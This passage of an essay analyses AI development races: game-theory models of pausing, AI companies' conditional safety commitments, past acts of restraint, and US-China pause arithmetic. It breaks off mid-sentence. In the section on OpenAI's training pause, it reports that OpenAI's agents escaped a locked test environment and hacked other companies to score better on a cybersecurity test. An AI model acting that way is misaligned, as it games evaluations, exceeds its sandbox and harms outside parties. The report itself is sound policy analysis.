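A company can't always tell whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider the case where news of a stop arrives after a random delay, during which the rival keeps working and the risk continues. With the figures in the table of payoffs, racing for ever is worth 1.2 years of current profit. Stopping first is worth 4.7 if the average delay is one year, but only 1.1 if it is 20 years, so with the longer delay a firm that expects its rival to continue until it hears the news will race as well. The break-even delay is 15 years, which is long because the assumed hazard rate of 1 is so high. With a rate of 0.6, it is 7 years.

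Faster news rules out racing forever but creates a smaller problem. Each firm would like to stop second, because it earns extra profit after its rival stops. Both firms may therefore continue past the upper limit, each waiting for the other to stop. They don't wait long, because the reward is only the extra profit earned during the delay, while the danger to both keeps growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay.

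They then add the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Such a rival merely carries on, while a rational one might follow a stop. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
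| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or never stop |
| Above about 17% | Racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, though some risk of it can remain |

If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because racing is worth little in the example. A firm that gambles on its rival risks losing 0.4 years of profit and may gain several years' worth.

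A small improvement in monitoring can make cooperation harder, even if a larger one would make it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is rational. If a firm takes two years on average to learn that the other has stopped, the two can agree to stop on the same day. If the delay falls to 15 months, each would rather keep working until it hears that the other has stopped, so neither stops. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow.

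### Slowing down and starting again

A second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down for a while and then speed up again, as a real company could. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and there is danger only when the more advanced system gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can either race or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

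Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20%, a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 16%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever the leading system is ahead of safety. What the firms do then depends on this rate:

| Yearly hazard rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | The firms race |
| 2% to 10% | They may race or keep pace with safety |
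| Above 10% | They can keep pace with safety, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

Each firm's profits grow by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep pace with safety, so neither wants a joint slowdown if the risk is below 2% a year. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of the 20%, so it will slow down alone only if the risk is above 10%. Even then, the slowdown protects it only until the rival catches up. Between 2% and 10%, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

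Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both outcomes are possible. A leader with a small lead earns 0.3448 times its initial profit rate if it races, and 0.3396 times, about 1.5% less, if it slows until its rival catches up and then races. Slowing is less profitable only because the rival doesn't slow too, since two firms that started level and kept pace with safety forever would each earn 0.4 times that rate, about 16% more than by racing.

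When the leader slows down, even a cooperative rival keeps going at full speed until it has caught up, and only then slows too. This adds no danger while the rival is behind. For the first few months, a cooperative rival and an uncooperative one would look the same, so an observer who saw Birch still working at full speed after Alder had slowed could not tell whether Birch was exploiting the slowdown.

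Companies also test new models in private before releasing them, which gives them time to cheat. If models stay hidden for six months and safety advances at half the top speed, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead of three months' full-speed progress before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep pace with safety only if this delay is short enough. A company that wants its rivals to slow down may therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased models.

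### Races with a single winner

In other models, the winner takes everything and the danger depends on how careful the winner was. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team decides how much speed to give up for safety, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

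Suppose Alder's capability is 0.2 higher than Birch's, both know this, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.6, Birch can win by choosing 0.39, and it prefers a 39% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. To keep Birch from overtaking it, Alder must cut its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

Here the leader's caution gives the laggard a new reason to speed up, which is true crowding out. This happens because the teams consider losing almost as bad as dying. If Birch valued a safe victory by Alder half as much as its own, Alder could raise its safety to 0.4 without tempting Birch to overtake.

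Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams may take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, whereas openness can help in Fudenberg and Koh's second model. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can cut corners when they know the race is close but can't respond when a rival slows down.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states trying to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. The model allows a disaster to be much worse than losing. Each state can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause in this model is closer to a slowdown than a stop.

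In one plotted case, losing safely is worth nothing and a small lead makes a big difference. Two evenly matched states can then keep to a joint pause if disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but neither would pause alone unless disaster was about 8.9 times as bad.

Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. The laggard would therefore race even if the leader did too, so the offset rate is zero. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", though the name might suggest that the laggard races because the leader paused.

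The leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but it lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15% to about 6%, because only a victory by the laggard is now dangerous. A rival that carries on doesn't undo this benefit, though it would if the danger depended on the most advanced system at each moment.

A company that leaves the race may also free up resources for its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry as a whole faster and more dangerous.

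By the same reasoning, if Alder closed and its engineers and computers all went to its rivals, each rival might speed up while the industry slowed down. This resembles carbon leakage, except that Alder's closure leaves fewer competitors and so less pressure to cut corners. In a large enough market, the firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

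People who think a pause is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him, as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

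If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a rival races whether or not the other developer stops. The stop doesn't change what the rival does, so the offset rate is zero.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when the label fits. In their model, published by the research institute RAND, two countries choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country with a fast rival wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore changes a country's expected payoff by

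(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the advantage of accelerating is 16 before subtracting the cost. When this advantage exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does. The last row of the table changes the model so that the danger is greater when both accelerate:

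| Cost to each country | Gain from accelerating if the rival is careful | Gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if either accelerates | 6 | 16 | Both accelerate |
| 30 if either accelerates | −14 | 16 | Both are careful, or both accelerate |
| 10 if one accelerates, 40 if both do | 6 | −14 | Exactly one accelerates |

In the original model, a country is less eager to accelerate when its rival is careful, because accelerating would bring on harm that it could otherwise avoid. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too.

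The changed version is a game of chicken. If the country that was accelerating becomes careful, the other starts to accelerate in response, so the offset rate is 1. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their original assumptions, but they note that the game would change if two fast countries created more risk than one. So if the danger comes mainly from whichever system is most advanced, rivals have reason either to stop too or to carry on as before. But if each additional racer adds a lot of danger, one developer's stopping can make racing safe enough to tempt another to join.

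The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when a disaster is so likely that a country no longer gains, on average, by building the system while its rival holds back. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9, and nothing changes if nobody builds. A country that builds alone then gains on average only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If a disaster is worth −99, the threshold is 1%. How bad it is to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a country can lose to its rival only if the rival is also racing.

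But the two sides may disagree about the risk. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and one side puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will build whatever happens, and the second then has reason to race too. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about Roussel and colleagues' model, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. And if both sides do fear disaster enough to prefer a joint pause, each must still be confident that the other has paused.

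Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can also show restraint, since each can punish the other for defecting. AGI makes this harder because the game ends when someone builds it. Abraham and colleagues therefore gave AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round and assumed that once either country accelerated, both would do so permanently.

If the cost is 10 and income is the same in every round until AGI arrives, the threat is enough to keep both countries careful when the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 62.5%. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. A country that expects AGI within months but would need a year to detect cheating has little reason to rely on the threat.

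All these models assume that people weigh risks and rewards carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to the risk of the person who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned comparison between these risk levels didn't support the researchers' hypothesis. Unsafe choices were linked instead to falling behind and to what the opponent had done.

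If companies behave similarly, one that pauses may find it hard to stay paused as its rival pulls ahead. But each participant's choices endangered only themselves, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if a rival's recklessness could destroy them too.

### Pausing from behind

A laggard that stops doesn't directly slow the most advanced system, so stopping can help only by changing what the leader does. A laggard that is very likely to lose anyway may prefer to stop so that the leader has time to be careful.

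The model of Roussel and colleagues can be used to illustrate this. Suppose again that the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, but that a disaster is now only as bad as winning is good. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the laggard's:

| | Leader races | Leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard races | 0.60, −0.05 | 0.57, 0.26 |
| Laggard pauses | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |

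The laggard does better by racing, whether the leader races or pauses, and a leader that expects this races too. But if the laggard commits to a pause, the leader's best response is to pause as well. The chance of disaster then falls from 15% to zero, and both are better off than if both had raced. The offset rate is −1, because the leader responds to the laggard's restraint with equal restraint.

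Once the leader has paused, however, the laggard could raise its payoff from 0.12 to 0.26 by starting again, so a promise not to restart is not enough. The laggard would have to make a restart slow or easy to detect, for example by dismantling equipment or admitting inspectors.

The argument also assumes that the laggard prefers the leader's victory to a disaster, which may not be true of bitter enemies. A system that comes second may still be very valuable. A laggard that thinks it has no chance could also be wrong, since a new idea can close a gap quickly. If there are several laggards, the leader may not feel safe when only one of them stops. Even a leader with no close rival might keep going if it thinks the risk is small.

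In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the follower has a reason not to pause. The leader slows down to let the follower catch up, and the two then keep pace with safety together. If the follower slows down, the leader has to wait longer and is therefore less willing to slow down.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a laggard gives up the most dangerous research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power.

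Whether the two developers reach a deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. When small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the laggard must be close enough to pose a threat, or the leader has no reason to make a deal. Sometimes a deal requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small.

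Stafford and Trager argue that sharing technology can work where paying the laggard would fail. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and go back to racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal. This ability to restart gives the leader a reason to keep the deal, whereas a laggard that pauses without a deal needs to show that it can't easily restart.

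## AI companies' acts of restraint and what their rivals did

Several AI companies have said in writing how much their caution depends on what their rivals do. A few have also held back a model or paused work, so these statements can be compared with a short record of actions.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic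 harm without such safeguards.

The pledge's default was to stop regardless of what competitors were doing, but it always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By 2025 Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic reversed that default on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the safeguards the company planned to adopt regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it couldn't commit to alone. Citing a collective action problem, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its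 ability to do safety research.

This is the weakest-link argument, and it doesn't involve crowding out, because the other developers are carrying on as before. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast about its rivals rather than their actions.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change in a post published the same day, giving three reasons. First, its tests of dangerous capabilities were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that the highest standard of protection against theft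 by foreign governments was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Only part of this defence concerns rivals, since more careful competitors wouldn't make a company's computers secure against a foreign intelligence service. A company that can't meet a safety standard can still stop, and the original pledge was written for that case. The defence therefore implies that the pledge might soon have forced Anthropic to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

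### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but made them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version, lists three:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
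| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

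A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The first two promises don't apply until a model meets one of these conditions.

The first covers a pause by the leader, the kind that does the most good. But a rival can end the pause by catching up. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its rival kept working at the same pace, the pause could last six months. If the rival worked 50% faster because Anthropic had paused, the pause would last only four months.

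The second promise makes Anthropic a conditional cooperator. It requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. Neither of the first two promises applies if three companies are equally far along and only two of them are careful, or if Anthropic can't tell how far along its rivals are. Such uncertainty may be common because companies test their models in private.

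Anthropic tried to soften this in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too. The July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which still leaves the decision with the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarised this clause as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

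The reasoning resembles the mining company's argument that its coal would only replace American coal. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little danger. The argument is more plausible for misuse than for accidents, because a model that escapes from OpenAI's computers is a new danger even if another company's model has already escaped.

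Google DeepMind's clause is broader and less precise. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company called the safety of frontier AI "a global public good". It warned that some safeguards do much less for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a reduction in its safeguards or to keep them above a rival's level.

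Taken at face value, these clauses make caution a strategic complement. The companies say they would do more if their rivals were careful, or less if their rivals were careless, and none says it would relax because others had become safer. One careless company could therefore lead several others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival, as long as it judged that the change would barely affect the overall risk.

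### The essay and the petition

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for the world to have a way to pause AI development. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI systems might become able to design their own successors. They thought that slowing down to deal with this would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

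Even on Anthropic's account, a lone pause by the leader has some value, because it gains time until a rival catches up. The drawback is that a rival that may be less careful then takes the lead. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much the leader, or anyone else, can learn about safety in that time, and on how different the new leader would be.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted a few days later, saw a way for Anthropic to act alone. The company with the best model could stop using it for frontier AI research and give everyone else access to it. By definition, he argued, the frontier would then not advance. This doesn't follow, because a rival could use the borrowed model to build a better one. But the proposal does draw attention to something the choice between pausing and racing leaves out: a leader can also restrict how it uses its own model. (Howard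 didn't want AI research to slow down. He was arguing that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit its warnings.)

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

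The blogger thezvi reprinted the petition in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier developers. An early tally found 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the petition. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording played down the danger.

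These are claims by interested parties. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's language. A company that believes a lone pause is useless can justify continuing to earn money, and a joint pause could protect the leaders from newer competitors. The claim that a lone pause is useless may still be true despite these interests. The employees who signed may know more than outsiders about the pressure inside their companies, but they don't necessarily know what a rival would do if their own company stopped.

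In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate among themselves without waiting for the federal government, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to slow down, a difficulty that an OpenAI employee who signed the petition also mentioned.

### Four acts of restraint

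The public record contains few cases in which a leading developer held something back and said so. The best known are these:

| Act of restraint | What the company held back | What rivals did in the following months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to November 2019 | The full version of GPT-2 | Some copied the staged release, others released similar models in full |
| Anthropic, 2022 to March 2023 | The first version of Claude | OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google hurried to respond |
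| Anthropic, from April 2026 | General access to Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model to vetted users and released a new general model |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, and one large training run for longer | Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause |

**GPT-2.** OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but released only a version less than a tenth of its full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

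OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had followed this example with similar staged releases. That same month, however, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model.

The graduates' copy is the clearest example of an offset among the four cases, because the graduates would have had little reason to recreate GPT-2 if OpenAI had already released it. Their copy undid much of the effect of the last two or three months of withholding, but not of the first six. Salesforce's model is a less clear example, because the company was developing language models for its own purposes and might have released this one anyway.

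By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after judging that its model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use.

The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had decided to launch ChatGPT quickly after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic had finished Claude but had not announced that it was holding the model back, so its rivals could hardly respond to its restraint. If the report is right, keeping Claude private made OpenAI hurry, because OpenAI expected Anthropic to launch soon. A public promise not to release Claude for a year might have had a different effect.

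Google had held back systems similar to ChatGPT for years, partly because of worries about safety. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. OpenAI's launch made Google less cautious, as one would expect from the companies' clauses on rivals. It doesn't follow that Google would have become more cautious if OpenAI had waited.

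On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to a few dozen organisations so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic reported that within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

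A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered vetted users a version of its own model for defensive cybersecurity work. It may have been imitating the restriction on Mythos, or it may already have been planning something similar. OpenAI had been treating its models as a high cybersecurity risk since February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Later in April it released a new general model, GPT-5.5, so the restriction on Mythos didn't stop its ordinary releases.

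Axios reported that the news about Mythos had pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic and OpenAI both faced a voluntary federal review process. Any caution that rivals showed that summer might have been a response to the government rather than to Anthropic.

Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting access to Mythos, but it did not stop developing AI. The restriction makes a real contribution to safety if the main danger comes from criminals using a model, but a much smaller one if the danger comes from the systems that companies build and use internally.

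**OpenAI's training pause.** On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company to try to score better on a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It reported great cost and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored.

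OpenAI ended its pause on smaller-scale training after two weeks and restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had caused some of the concern, with restrictions on its most advanced cybersecurity uses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the pause might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

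Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. On 14 August, according to Axios, it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause as long as it applied the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI published its full account four days later, although Altman had already said in July that the company had paused training. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that it was carrying on, but contains no sign that Anthropic sped up because OpenAI had paused.

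Two weeks also gave rivals little time to react. A company that heard about the pause in late July would have had only days to change its plans before much of OpenAI's training resumed.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its systems had just broken into another company's computers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A company that stops to fix a problem it would have to fix anyway contributes less than its lost time suggests, and its rivals have less reason to feel obliged to respond in kind.

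### Why four cases can't settle the question

In all four cases, some rivals carried on. In the GPT-2 case, others followed the example of restraint, while at least one group did more because of it. In the Mythos case, OpenAI may have partly followed. Turning these cases into an offset rate would be a mistake.

AI companies release models so often that a rival's release will soon follow almost any act of restraint. If a company has four rivals and each releases a major model every four months, about three of those releases will fall in any three-month period, whether or not the company holds anything back. To tell whether a release was a reaction to the restraint, a researcher would need to know what the rival had planned beforehand. Companies rarely publish those plans, and a spring launch may depend on training that began the previous autumn.

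The cases are also unusual because companies choose when to hold back. They are more likely to do so when they have a comfortable lead, as Anthropic believed it had in 2022, or when something has gone wrong, as at OpenAI in 2026. Rivals might respond differently to a company that stopped for a year during a close race. No leading developer has tried this, so there is no direct evidence on the case that worries Anthropic most.

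The effect of learning about a danger can also be mistaken for the effect of a rival's restraint. When Anthropic announced Mythos, other companies learned both that it was limiting access to the model and that AI could now find old security flaws in important software. If they then became more careful about hacking, they might have done so even if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

Better evidence would come from internal records. If OpenAI's rivals had written training schedules in early July 2026, someone with access could check whether they moved any runs earlier or later after hearing about the pause. Anthropic's third promise offers a smaller test. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that developers should have to produce structured safety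 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If these practices are significantly better than Anthropic's and no more expensive to adopt, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match them. An outside reviewer could ask whether it has done so.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The best evidence of crowding in comes from company policies. Anthropic says that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. The dates roughly fit that claim. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

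By 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with such policies, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks. Most of the companies that published later had made this promise. So at most two of the eleven other companies adopted a framework simply because Anthropic had one.

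Even those two may have had other reasons. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle increasingly capable models. METR, then part of another organisation, was also promoting such policies and had advised Anthropic on its policy. Anthropic's example probably helped the others see what such a policy could look like, but they were already under pressure to produce one.

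Since then, governments have made frameworks compulsory for many developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar requirements. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. When announcing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. Regulation therefore explains the newer document but not the older one.

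Voluntary policies can also affect rivals through regulation. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers can see from a voluntary policy that a rule is workable, and the rule then applies even to companies that would never have copied Anthropic. This route is slow, though. More than two years passed between Anthropic's first policy and the day California's law took effect.

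Both documents and safeguards have spread. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). It says some other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI introduced stronger biological safeguards with a new product that July, but it had warned since the spring that its models were approaching the level at which its own framework would require such safeguards.

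None of this shows that more companies are willing to stop training. A classifier costs money and annoys some customers, but a company can add one without slowing its training. The laws require large developers to publish a framework and explain changes to it, but largely let them decide what to promise in it. Less than eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its default of pausing.

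## A slowdown by one country: the United States and China

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Much of the opposition was about China. Thiessen (2026) argued in *The AI danger that matters most?* that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge if it had a moratorium. Lawfare quotes similar warnings from senior senators of both parties.

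Amodei also takes the objection seriously. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down as well. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

Johnson's argument requires only that China keeps developing AI. Thiessen adds a claim by Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, that countries which fall behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI will build better AI.

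Chinese officials and scholars haven't offered to slow down. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the foreign ministry answered Amodei by calling for the "open and inclusive development" of AI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought the American companies were insincere. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said these companies all want others to slow down while they keep running. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had argued in June that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities.

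In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Scott Singer attributes the rejection mainly to geopolitics and thinks China's position could change once Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Some American researchers also dispute that China would cancel out a US slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models.

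### A 12-month pause with a 6-month lead

Suppose every American company stops improving its models for 12 months, and the best Chinese model is 6 months behind the best American one. Before the pause, both countries were advancing at the same pace. Without a pause, the most capable system in the world would have improved by 12 months' worth of progress. With one, the result depends on China's pace:

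| China's pace, compared with before | China's progress | Advance in the world's best system | Share of the delay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 months | None | None |
| Three quarters | 9 months | 3 months | A quarter |
| Unchanged | 12 months | 6 months | Half |
| One and a half times | 18 months | 12 months | All |

If *T* is the length of the pause, *L* the lead and *r* China's pace, then

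share of the delay lost = *r* − *L*/*T*

or zero if that is negative. Writing *r* as 1 + (*r* − 1) separates continuation from reaction:

share lost = (1 − *L*/*T*) + (*r* − 1)

The first bracket is the loss if China continues at its old pace, and the second is the offset rate. If China speeds up to one and a half times its old pace, half of the loss comes from its continuing and half from its reaction. If it slows to three quarters of its old pace, the offset rate is −0.25, and the loss is half what it would have been had China continued as before.

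The length of the pause and all four paces are assumptions. The 6-month lead is an assumption too, though it falls within the range of current estimates. The formula also treats progress as steady and measurable on a single scale, and supposes that no American company cheats. A different lead changes the result considerably:

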